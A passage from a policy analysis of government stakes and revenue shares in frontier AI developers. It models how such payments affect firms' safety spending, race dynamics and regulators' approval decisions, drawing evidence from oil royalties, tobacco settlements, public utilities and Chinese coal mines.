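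On 23 November Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. He then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" (Mint). On 1 December senior officials said these comments "should be taken seriously", but nobody had announced a deal by 2 December.

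It is unclear how a deal would work. The government turned Intel's grants into stock, but it has not given Nvidia equivalent funding, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. To get stock from OpenAI or Anthropic without a new tax, the government would need to buy it or offer something else the company wanted, such as permission to release a model.

Other governments have bought stock. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three funding rounds, and Chong reports that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price. The stake is about 1 per cent of the company. The United States could do the same without a licence or a threat, but it would have to spend public money and could lose it.

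### Could a shareholder stop a dangerous release?

Sanders wants the commissioners to use their votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", in the words of his bill summary. But shareholders rarely vote on products. In an American company, they elect the board, which appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and other managers normally decide what to release.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month that its own testers consider dangerous. A government with a passive stake on Intel's terms would have no right to see the test results and would have to vote with the board on most matters. Selling its shares would not stop the release. If it were free to vote against the board, it could oppose the directors at the next annual meeting or sue to see company records, as two Nvidia shareholders did over the chip payments. The model would probably be on sale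 long before either had any effect.

A board seat would help more, mainly by giving the government information. A public director could ask for the test results and try to persuade the other directors to delay, but would have only one vote on a board of ten. Directors also owe duties to the company, usually including confidentiality, so a public director might not be free to pass the results to a regulator.

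A government with a majority of the votes could replace the board, and the new board could stop a model's release. The Sanders bill provides for exactly half the votes, just short of a majority, but in a large listed company that would usually be enough because many small shareholders do not vote. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* quotes Sanders as also wanting equal representation for the public, presumably on company boards, where a vote on the release could end in a tie.

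The commissioners would also have to want to stop the release. Public safety is one of their five goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A delay that protected the public could reduce both the fund's value and the annual payments.

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, would add a "golden share", which gives its holder special control rights however little stock it owns. The US government has one in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. With a golden share covering model releases, the government could block a dangerous release if it learned of the danger in time. But the developer would then need the government's permission to release a model, as it would under a licence. The government's other stock would not strengthen the veto.

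The government has already influenced AI companies without owning stock in them. Its June export order led Anthropic to take two models offline. According to Kasanmascheff, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, it said that input from senior US officials had reassured its board about national security. Neither episode shows that officials used their influence well.

### Owning a company and regulating it

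DeHaven told CBS News that the government cannot act as a neutral referee if it "now has a personal stake in the teams". The government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can sue, prosecute or subsidise them. As a shareholder, it could gain by treating its own companies gently or their competitors harshly. If halting a model cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent from the offer price, a 5 per cent stake would lose $7.5 billion and a 50 per cent stake would lose $75 billion. Losses that large might lead even an honest official to look for a milder remedy.

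Avi-Yonah cites Dean Baker's argument that corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner in every profitable company, entitled to 21 per cent of the profits. That has not made regulation impossible, so a public shareholding might not either. But the tax applies to all companies, so the government gains little if one takes business from another. If it held shares in one developer, it could gain when that developer took business from a competitor. The share price would also be public every trading day, and Trump regularly boasts about Intel's, according to Primack.

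Supporters of public ownership also reply that an independent fund can hold the stock, so that the officials who review models do not manage the investment. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to Norway's fund and to CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. They add that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent than the Intel deal and subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

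This reply is most convincing for a fund that does very little. A fund with a passive 5 per cent of each leading developer would create only a modest conflict of interest but have almost no control over safety. A commission that used half the votes to block releases would be a second regulator, with a large financial interest in the companies it controlled. Its members would not be very independent of the president either, since he would nominate them, though the bill would limit him to a list provided by Congress.

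Avi-Yonah also warns that voters may blame the government for an accident at a company it partly owns. He thinks this could discourage politicians from taking the stock. If they took it anyway, the fear of blame might make them more careful, or slower to admit that something had gone wrong. The record of publicly owned firms under regulation is a better guide than the fund's design to which effect is more likely.

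Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, prefer wider private ownership to government ownership. Private ownership would remove the government's direct conflict of interest, but voters who owned AI stock would still have a financial reason to want models approved, just as they would if they received an annual payment from a public fund.

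## How a revenue share changes a developer's spending on safety

Whether a developer pays the state in cash or in stock, it still decides how carefully to test a model and when to release it. A revenue share can affect the developer's caution in two opposing ways. It makes the company's future business less valuable, so the company has less reason to protect that business from an accident. But it also makes extra sales less profitable, so the company has less reason to rush a release. A small hypothetical example shows when each effect is stronger.

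### When safety protects future sales

A developer expects future sales of $100 billion and costs of $70 billion. An accident would end the business before it made any of those sales. The probability of an accident, *p*, depends on how much the developer spends on safety now, *s*, in billions of dollars:

*p* = 0.2 × e^(−0.5*s*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With no safety spending, the probability is 20 per cent, and each extra $1 billion removes about 39 per cent of whatever risk remains. The developer chooses *s* to make the following as large as possible:

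(1 − *p*) × *V* − *s*

*V* is future sales less costs and the state's share. It is $30 billion without a revenue share and $15 billion with a 15 per cent share. The table shows what each extra $1 billion of safety spending is worth to the developer.

| Safety spending | Accident probability | Worth without a share | Worth with a 15 per cent revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | Falls from 20 to 12.1 per cent | $2.36 billion | $1.18 billion |
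| Second $1 billion | Falls from 12.1 to 7.4 per cent | $1.43 billion | $0.72 billion |
| Third $1 billion | Falls from 7.4 to 4.5 per cent | $0.87 billion | $0.43 billion |

Without a revenue share, the developer gains from spending a second billion on safety, but not from spending all of a third. The share makes the developer lose money even on the second billion.

Spending on safety lowers *p* at a rate of 0.5 × *p* per billion dollars, so each extra dollar gains the developer 0.5 × *p* × *V* dollars. The developer stops when that gain falls to one dollar, which happens at *p* = 2 ÷ *V* and *s* = 2 × ln(*V* ÷ 10). Without a share, it spends about $2.2 billion and accepts an accident probability of 6.7 per cent. With the share, it spends about $0.8 billion and accepts 13.3 per cent. A revenue share of 20 per cent would reduce *V* to $10 billion, and the developer would then spend nothing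 on safety.

By contrast, a 50 per cent profit share does not change how much the developer spends on safety if it can deduct that spending. The state takes half of what safety spending protects but also bears half of its cost. The developer keeps half of (1 − *p*) × 30 − *s*, and the value of *s* that maximises the full amount also maximises half of it.

| | No share | 15 per cent revenue share | 50 per cent profit share, safety costs deductible |
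|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $2.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Accident probability | 6.7 per cent | 13.3 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| State's expected receipts | Nothing | $13.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Developer's expected gain | $25.8 billion | $12.2 billion | $12.9 billion |

The state collects almost the same amount either way, but the revenue share doubles the risk of an accident. This result depends on the deduction. Without it, the developer would pay the full cost of safety to protect only $15 billion, and would spend $0.8 billion, the same as under the revenue share. A deduction is also worth less to a company that has no profits yet and must wait years to use it.

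The example assumes that the developer cannot raise its prices, pays nothing to outsiders hurt by an accident, and can afford whatever safety spending it wants. It also assumes that an accident destroys the whole business. If an accident cost the developer only a tenth of its future profit, the developer would spend nothing on safety even without a revenue share, so the share could not make it spend less.

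### When safety means waiting

Some safety measures take time more than money. Suppose a developer could release a model now or test it for three more months. If releasing now would bring in $8 billion of extra sales and add $7 billion of costs, perhaps because the developer would have to rent computing power at short notice, the developer would gain $1 billion by skipping the extra testing.

If releasing a model early adds $8 billion in sales and $7 billion in costs, the developer gains $1 billion by doing so. A 15 per cent revenue share takes $1.2 billion of the extra sales, which turns that gain into a $0.2 billion loss, so the developer waits. If the extra costs are only $2 billion, the share cuts the gain from $6 billion to $4.8 billion, and the developer still releases early. A 50 per cent profit share would not change the decision in either case, because the developer would keep half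 the gain.

The low-cost version seems more realistic for a finished model. The developer has already paid for the training, so the only costs that affect its choice are those of serving customers sooner. The revenue share delays the release only if these costs exceed 85 per cent of the extra sales.

Early release may also raise the probability of an accident that ends the business. The developer then weighs the gain from early sales against the future profit it might lose, and the revenue share reduces both. The next table shows how much extra accident risk the developer would accept if its safety spending stayed the same.

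| Cost of making $8 billion in early sales | Risk accepted without a share | Risk accepted with a 15 per cent revenue share |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 3.3 percentage points | None |
| $5.6 billion | 8 points | 8 points |
| $2 billion | 20 points | 32 points |

At a cost of $2 billion, for example, the share reduces the gain by a fifth but halves the future profit at stake, so the developer becomes more willing to gamble. The effect reverses above $5.6 billion, the cost at which early sales have the same 30 per cent profit margin as the rest of the business. So the revenue share makes this developer more patient only if early sales are less profitable than its other sales.

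Waiting reduces risk only if the developer uses the time to find and fix problems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) shows that the advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but that companies may also hold back to learn from a competitor's release. If every company waits for another to go first, a revenue share that discourages release makes the problem worse.

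### Harm to people outside the company

These calculations leave out the harm an accident would do to outsiders. If the accident costs outsiders $200 billion, as in the earlier example, the revenue share raises expected public harm from $13.3 billion to $26.7 billion. The increase is slightly more than the $13 billion the state expects to collect. The developer would make the same choices whether the harm were $2 billion or $2 trillion, because it pays for none of the damage.

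If courts could make the developer pay the full $200 billion in legal liability, an accident would cost it $230 billion, including its own lost profit. It would then spend about $6.3 billion on safety, which would reduce the probability of an accident to 0.9 per cent. Adding the revenue share would barely change these figures, because the developer would still lose $215 billion in an accident.

However, a company whose business has just ended may be unable to pay. If it could pay only $10 billion, it would accept an accident probability of 5 per cent without the revenue share and 8 per cent with it. A government could require insurance, but an insurer would have to be willing to cover losses of this size.

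The state could instead charge for expected harm in advance. At an accident probability of 6.7 per cent, the charge would be $13.3 billion, about what the revenue share raises. But spending another $1 billion on safety would cut the charge by about $5 billion, while the revenue share on each sale would stay the same. The developer would keep spending until the accident probability fell to 0.9 per cent, the same as under full liability, and would then owe only $1.7 billion. A harm charge that works well therefore raises little money, which may make it less attractive to a finance ministry.

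Economists call this a corrective tax. Faivre and Cen list correcting behaviour as one of three reasons to tax AI, along with redistributing the gains and funding regulators. They stress that the tax's effect depends on what the state taxes. For example, a tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier use. By the same logic, a tax on sales encourages a developer to reduce its taxable sales, which are only loosely related to danger.

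Officials can calculate a revenue share from invoices, whereas a charge based on the probability of an accident would require them to estimate that probability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes, in its advice on regulating frontier AI, that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If an authority estimated the probability at 1 per cent when it was 7 per cent, it would charge far too little. A developer could also spend money on persuading officials that its model is safe instead of on making it safe. Liability avoids the need for an estimate in advance, but the developer pays only after an accident has happened.

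A revenue share could still pay for safety work by the state, such as testing laboratories, if the government spent the money that way. But that spending would not give the developer any extra reason to be careful.

### If customers pay the revenue share

In this example, the charge would not change the developer's behaviour if the developer could pass all of it on to customers. To keep $100 billion after a 15 per cent share, it would have to raise prices until its sales reached about $117.6 billion. If customers bought just as much as before, the developer's future profit would return to $30 billion and its safety spending to $2.2 billion. But it would also recover the full $8 billion from early sales, so a release that cost $7 billion would again be worth rushing.

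A developer that recovers part of the state's share by raising prices offsets only part of the share's effect on safety spending. If higher prices raised sales to only $108 billion, the state would take $16.2 billion and leave the developer with $21.8 billion of future profit. The developer would then spend about $1.6 billion on safety and accept a 9.2 per cent probability of an accident.

How much of the share a developer can pass on to customers depends mainly on its competitors. If every seller owes the same share, they can all raise prices together. Raising prices is much harder if customers can switch to a foreign developer outside the licensing system or download a free model. Some who switch might use models the authority has never examined, which could reduce safety even if the licensed developer's own spending stays the same. Nvidia reported that it could not pass on any of the 25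 per cent duty on its chips, but the Chinese government was also holding back purchases.

### A race between developers

So far the developer has not had to worry about losing to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced an influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

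A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *E*. Armstrong and colleagues call *E* "enmity", and it ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a competitor's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *E* times the level of safety. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1 ÷ *n* when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

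Safety = *μ* ÷ (*E* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With three teams, a *μ* of 1 and an *E* of 0.5, safety is 0.67 and the probability of disaster is 33 per cent. With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 60 per cent. A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

If the state takes the same fraction of every team's payoff, safety stays the same, because the gain from cutting safety and the loss from a disaster shrink by the same proportion. The size of the prize does not appear in the formula for safety, which depends on the gap between winning and losing, relative to the value of winning.

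A revenue share can widen that gap. Suppose the winner has sales of $100 billion, the runner-up has sales of $85 billion, and each has costs of $70 billion. Their profits are $30 billion and $15 billion, so *E* is 0.5. The table extends the model to different payments, with three teams and a *μ* of 1.

| Payment | Winner keeps | Runner-up keeps | *E* | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
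| None | $30 billion | $15 billion | 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 15 per cent profit share from both | $25.5 billion | $12.75 billion | 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 15 per cent revenue share from both | $15 billion | $2.25 billion | 0.85 | 61 per cent |
| 15 per cent profit share from the winner only | $25.5 billion | $15 billion | 0.41 | 19 per cent |

The revenue share takes half of the winner's profit but 85 per cent of the runner-up's. Second place is then worth little, so all the teams take greater risks to come first. The share might discourage one team from entering the race, but with two teams left and the same *E* of 0.85, the probability of disaster would still be 41 per cent. The numbers depend on both companies having the same costs. A runner-up that spent much less might keep a larger fraction of its profit than the winner.

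Charging only the winner works better in this example, and the windfall clause works similarly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model and found that it improves safety because the teams compete for a smaller part of the market. In one example with two teams, companies would gain even from pledging the entire prize, provided they considered the donations at most 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

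In their equations, the clause makes the race safer because the losers value the causes that receive the money. If the losers valued the donations no more than a disaster, the clause would have no effect on safety. This matters for a payment to the state because a developer that lost the race might value a fund for AI safety research or payments to the public, but would probably care less about general government revenue.

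Charging the leader more also carries a risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models a race with different prices for computing power, finds that subsidies to bring competitors' capabilities closer together can backfire by leading them to take fewer safety precautions. A developer with a large lead can take more care without falling behind.

A payment from the leader alone could have the same effect if it took money from the leader's research. In the version of the Armstrong model where everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by *E*. With a lead of 0.2 and an *E* of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If the payment reduced *E* to 0.41 but also halved the lead, safety would fall to about 0.24. A government would want to narrow the gap in rewards but not the gap in capability, and it is hard to see how one payment could do that.

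### Later models of the race

More recent work supports the idea that a smaller prize can slow a race, but only if the rest of the business stays intact. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Each keeps its business unless there is a catastrophe, and all three compete for a separate commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives early. When the prize makes up half the total value at stake, the companies put 50 per cent of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. When it makes up a quarter, research falls to about 8 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent.

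That is a big improvement, but achieving it would take a very large charge. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times as much as the business each company keeps regardless. To bring the prize down to a quarter of the total, the state would have to take two-thirds of it and nothing from those businesses. If it took the same fraction of both, the companies would race just as fast. A revenue share could even speed them up if the ordinary business had much thinner margins than the prize.

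A direct limit on speed reduces the risk much more in this model. If one rule set the same research level for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. If a single company slowed to that level alone, the probability would fall only to 57 per cent. A licence that covers one developer and not its competitors may therefore reduce the risk far less than a rule that covers them all.

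The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan also holds each company's safety effort constant and leaves out its income from customers and any losses outside the industry. The result is therefore about the speed of research and cannot show how a charge on everyday sales would affect spending on safety.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that each decide when to stop developing. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk of disaster from a further advance exceeds the percentage increase in profit it would bring. A profit share does not move this point, because it takes the same fraction of profit before and after the advance.

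A revenue share changes how much disaster risk a company will accept to keep making progress. If a month of progress would add $3 billion to sales of $100 billion at no extra cost, profit would grow from $30 billion to $33 billion, or by 10 per cent. With a 15 per cent revenue share, it would grow from $15 billion to $17.55 billion, or by 17 per cent. The company would therefore keep going at a monthly disaster risk of up to 17 per cent instead of 10. If the extra sales cost $2.7 billion, however, the revenue share would turn the gain into a loss and the company would stop. As with early release, the revenue share raises the risk the company will accept when the margin on the extra sales is above 30 per cent, and lowers it when the margin is below that.

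What developers know about each other's capabilities may affect safety more than what they pay. Armstrong and colleagues found that races are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With three teams and an *E* of 0.5, making capabilities public raises the probability of disaster from 33 to 53 per cent. In another paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their internal progress. The findings differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while the companies in the newer one can respond to each other. AI companies behave more like those in the newer model, so a licence that required developers to report their internal capabilities could improve safety even if it charged them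 nothing.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies would find it easier to slow down if they took some account of the losses to society. This is an argument for liability, which would make them do so.

The overall effect on safety of taking money out of the industry is uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each company more resources always makes artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how many companies are competing. A revenue share that left each company with less to spend would presumably delay the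 technology, but might not make it safer.

These results are all theoretical. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affect how much risk the player takes. But these findings came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment varied only the risk to the players themselves, so it did not test the effect of a smaller prize or of harm to anyone else.

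### Evidence from other industries

The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a US tax on medical devices. From January 2013 until Congress suspended the tax at the end of 2015, manufacturers owed 2.3 per cent of their device sales. Like a revenue share, the tax took no account of costs. *Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance* (Lee, 2018) compared device companies with other high-tech companies before and after the tax began, using data from 2006 to 2015, and found that the tax reduced research and development (R&D), sales, margins and earnings. Iowa State University's *Tax hurts investment in medical device research and development* puts the cut in R&D at $34 million.

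Some dispute that the tax did much damage. National Center for Health Research's *Is the Medical Device Tax Fair?* cites the Congressional Research Service's conclusion that the effect on companies was minimal because the tax was small. Manufacturers also expected to gain customers, since the same law extended health insurance to more people. The insurance expansion makes the tax's effect hard to isolate, although Lee's comparison with other industries is a reasonable attempt.

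Even if Lee is right about R&D, the result could fit either half of the example. Device companies use R&D both to make their products safer and to bring new, possibly risky products to market, so a cut could mean less care or fewer hasty launches. Lee measured spending, not injuries or recalls, so his findings cannot show which effect was larger.

The tax was hardest on companies with thin margins, as *New Research Provides More Reasons to Repeal the Medical Device Tax* rightly points out, though its publisher, the Tax Foundation, opposed the tax. A revenue share is hard on the runner-up in the race example for the same reason.

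Governments may also gain less revenue than the headline rate suggests. *The Medical Device Excise Tax*, a Congressional Research Service report, projected that the tax would bring in $30.6 billion over ten years but add only $24.4 billion to total revenue, because receipts from other taxes would fall. A revenue share that reduced a developer's taxable profit would also lower receipts from other taxes.

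Scaling up Lee's result would be unwise, because a 15 per cent share is more than six times the rate of the device tax and frontier developers have little in common with syringe makers. A better test would compare maintenance spending and accident records before and after a change in royalty rates at mines or oil fields, which also pay a percentage of sales and can seriously harm outsiders. However, a careless AI developer may endanger far more people than a mine that skips maintenance, which mostly risks its own output and workers.

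## How the money changes what the authority approves and enforces

A revenue share can change the licensing authority's decisions as well as the developer's, because it gives officials a financial reason to approve a model they should refuse. Suppose a model would bring the public $20 billion of benefits in a year, counting the gains to customers, workers and the developer's shareholders, but its expected harm to the public is $28 billion. The authority should refuse it, because approval would leave the public $8 billion worse off. But the model would also have sales of $100 billion, and a 15 per cent share would give the state $15 billion. An authority that adds this to the benefits finds a surplus of $7 billion and approves the model.

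This counts the same money twice, because the $20 billion already includes the $15 billion, which comes from the developer or its customers. The authority could make a small allowance for the taxes that the payment replaces. If raising a dollar through other taxes costs the economy $1.20, the payment saves $3 billion, but the public is still $5 billion worse off. Officials would wrongly approve this model if they counted anything more than 53 cents of each dollar of revenue as a benefit.

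When a country charges a foreign developer, however, the $15 billion comes from abroad and is a real gain to the nation. If the $20 billion of benefits and the $28 billion of harm both fall on its own people, approval leaves the country as a whole $7 billion better off.

The same problem arises after approval. Suppose the authority licensed a model when its testers put the expected harm at $10 billion a year. They then find a fault that raises the figure to $28 billion, and the developer needs three months to fix it. Suspending the licence for those three months would avoid $7 billion of expected harm and deprive the public of $5 billion of benefits, so the authority should suspend it. But the state would also lose $3.75 billion of revenue, and an authority that counts this loss too will leave the model on sale. It might fine the developer instead, since a fine brings in money and lets sales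 continue, even if only a suspension would remove the danger.

### Does a lasting share make the state careful?

Supporters of a revenue share expect the state to insist on care, because a disaster would cut off its future payments. To include this in the example, let *p* be the probability of an accident and *F* the future receipts that the accident would destroy. An authority that counts the revenue approves the model if the following is positive:

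20 − 28 + 15 − *p* × *F*

The authority refuses once *p* × *F* exceeds $7 billion. The table shows how much future revenue would have to be at stake before it refused.

| Probability of an accident | Cost to outsiders | Future receipts at stake before the authority refuses | Years of receipts at $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $280 billion | $70 billion | About 5 |
| 1 per cent | $2.8 trillion | $700 billion | About 47 |
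| 0.1 per cent | $28 trillion | $7 trillion | About 467 |

The expected public harm is $28 billion in every row. The supporters' argument is plausible for fairly likely accidents of moderate size, but it fails for rare catastrophes because the state cannot lose more than its future receipts, however great the harm to everyone else.

Even the first row holds only if officials care about revenue five years away, probably after the next election, and the accident ends the payments completely. The share would make them more careful than they would be without it only if *p* × *F* exceeded the full $15 billion, which at a 10 per cent risk means *F* would have to exceed ten years of receipts. A government also has other reasons to fear an accident, such as hospital bills and angry voters, but it would have those without a revenue share.

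No authority has yet approved or rejected a frontier model while collecting a share of its sales, so the evidence on how officials behave has to come from other industries.

### A regulator that collected oil royalties

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the money. It also issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. The companies paid royalties on the volume and value of what they produced, minus certain costs, which is close to a revenue share. Offshore royalties brought the federal government about $12 billion a year, according to a minority report for the House Oversight Committee (2009).

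On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed, put the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

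The commission also blamed the regulator. It found that, over many years, political demand for lease revenues and industry pressure for faster permits had often combined to push MMS towards putting development ahead of safety. The agency already managed revenue and oil resources in separate divisions, but this did not prevent what the commission called "a confusion of goals". According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, said that the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

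Some of the clearest failures were in rule-making. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to manage the risks of all their operations, including contractors' work, under one documented system. The industry objected, and MMS did not adopt the rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also dropped a plan to collect more accident data after the White House budget office agreed with companies that compliance would cost too much. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas.

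It is harder to say how much of this the royalties caused. MMS was short of staff and expertise, and a 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil whether or not it collected royalties. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts more weight on what politicians and the public wanted. Before BP had capped the well, attention had returned to encouraging exploration as a way to control energy costs. On this view, an agency with no revenue to collect might have been almost as lenient.

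A comparison with Europe also suggests that royalties were only part of the problem. According to a law journal article by Weaver, deaths per hour worked in US offshore oil and gas from 2004 to 2009 were more than four times as high as in European waters. Weaver notes that the commission thought different regulation was the most likely explanation. Britain and Norway also earn large sums from offshore oil, but operators in the North Sea have to present a "safety case", which is structured evidence that they have assessed the risks of a particular operation and can manage them. A government can evidently take a large share of an industry's proceeds and still require it to prove that it is safe.

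The American case nevertheless counts against the idea that a lasting share makes the state careful. The government had decades of royalties to protect, and it still put off the safety rule. The spill cost more than a year's worth of those royalties, but the ban on deepwater drilling that followed was temporary, so the government probably lost much less in revenue than the spill did in harm.

The comparison with frontier AI is fairly close. MMS oversaw a technology that had advanced faster than its expertise, and serious accidents were rare enough for both the agency and the industry to become complacent. One difference is that the US government owns the seabed, which gives it a claim to payment regardless of its views on safety, but it does not own the models.

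### States that helped a company keep paying

A government that depends on a company's payments may also try to protect the company from other people's claims. American states did this for the cigarette maker Philip Morris in 2003.

In a 1998 settlement, tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $206 billion over 25 years, in annual amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. An Illinois judge later awarded $10.1 billion to smokers who said that Philip Morris had misled them about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a bond guaranteeing that the smokers would be paid if it lost, and the judge set the bond at $12 billion. According to the Washington State Attorney General, Philip Morris wrote to the states' attorneys general that it would not make its next settlement payment if it had to post that much.

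The payment, about $2.5 billion, was due on 15 April. Thirty-seven attorneys general asked the judge to lower the bond, the Los Angeles Times reported in *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. In a brief quoted by the Washington State Attorney General, they asked for an amount that would "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states" but still protect the Illinois smokers. Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, said many states had counted on the money in their budgets, according to News On 6's *Attorneys general ask judge to lower Philip Morris bond*.

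Byron agreed to accept $6.8 billion in guarantees instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*. This left the smokers with $5.2 billion less security than his original order. An appeals court ruled in July that he had to follow the usual rule, so he restored the $12 billion bond in August. The Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again on 16 September (KFF Health News, *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*).

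The states did not defend the company's cigarettes or ask the court to overturn the verdict. They also told Philip Morris they would sue if it missed the payment, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. A lower bond may have been sensible in its own right, since a bankrupt Philip Morris would have been little use to the smokers either. But the brief's stated purpose included protecting the states' money, and 37 attorneys general would probably not have taken an interest in an Illinois appeal bond otherwise.

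Dependence affected states differently. California, which had the most to lose at $330.7 million, did not sign, and neither did Maine, which was owed $20 million. Oklahoma signed although it expected only $27 million. Philip Morris's parent company had earned more than $11 billion the year before, and Maine's attorney general said it was hard to know whether Philip Morris could afford both the bond and the payment. The Bangor Daily News praised him for not taking the company at its word.

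This is only one episode, but it shows how a revenue share could weaken legal liability as a safeguard. A developer that owed billions to accident victims could warn the government that paying them would endanger the state's share. Officials who had already committed next year's receipts would have a reason to listen and the power to change the law.

### Public plants and local coal mines

Governments can also be lenient towards businesses they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. According to Newswise, it used records from 2000 to 2011 for power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

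If fear of blame made governments careful owners, the public facilities should have had better records. They had worse ones. A summary from LSE, the London School of Economics, gives the main differences between public and private facilities:

| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at public facilities | 20 per cent more likely to have committed high-priority violations | 14 per cent more health violations on average, and 29 per cent more likely to commit monitoring violations |
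| Penalties for public violators | 20 per cent less likely to be fined, and 1 per cent less likely to receive a punitive sanction | 3 per cent less likely to receive formal enforcement |

The differences in violations are substantial, but the differences in penalties are mixed, and only the gap in fines is large. A regulator may have a good reason not to fine a city, because the taxpayers who drink the bad water would pay the fine.

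Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A private company normally complies if breaking the rule would cost more than following it. A public utility may have to raise its charges to pay for compliance, which can lose elected officials votes. It can also appeal to politicians more easily, and a regulator suffers politically for punishing another part of government. These pressures exist even if the regulator receives no money from the utility, so keeping an AI fund's dividends away from the licensing authority would not remove the problem.

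The findings apply mainly to a government that controls a developer, as it might under the Sanders bill. A city that owns a waterworks runs it and sets its budget, whereas a fund with a passive 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would do neither. The study also compares existing public and private facilities, which may differ in other ways that affect compliance, such as the age of their equipment.

Coal mining in China provides evidence on a closer relationship, in which officials may share in the gains from unsafe work. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) studied what happened when the central government gave local governments more control over mines and later took it back. In the model set out in an earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), a mine can choose a safer method or a more profitable but more dangerous one, which a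 local government allows if it colludes with the mine. The model predicts more deaths where officials have more control and can collude more easily, and fewer where the media are more likely to expose them.

They tested this with data on Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2005, comparing the period of local control from 1998 to 2000 with the years of central control before and after. Death rates were higher under local control. The return to central control makes this evidence more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a steady national trend would not explain both the rise and the later fall.

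However, the data are poor. Small mines often hid accidents, and local officials had reasons to report fewer deaths. If officials hid more deaths when they controlled the mines, the true increase was larger than Jia and Nie measured, but this is uncertain. The study also measures who controlled the mines, not how much money local governments received from them. It supports the idea that a regulator close to an industry will tolerate danger when both gain from it, but it cannot show what a published 15 per cent share would do. A developer and an authority that negotiated their terms in private would be more like the Chinese case.

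### Drug reviews with a deadline

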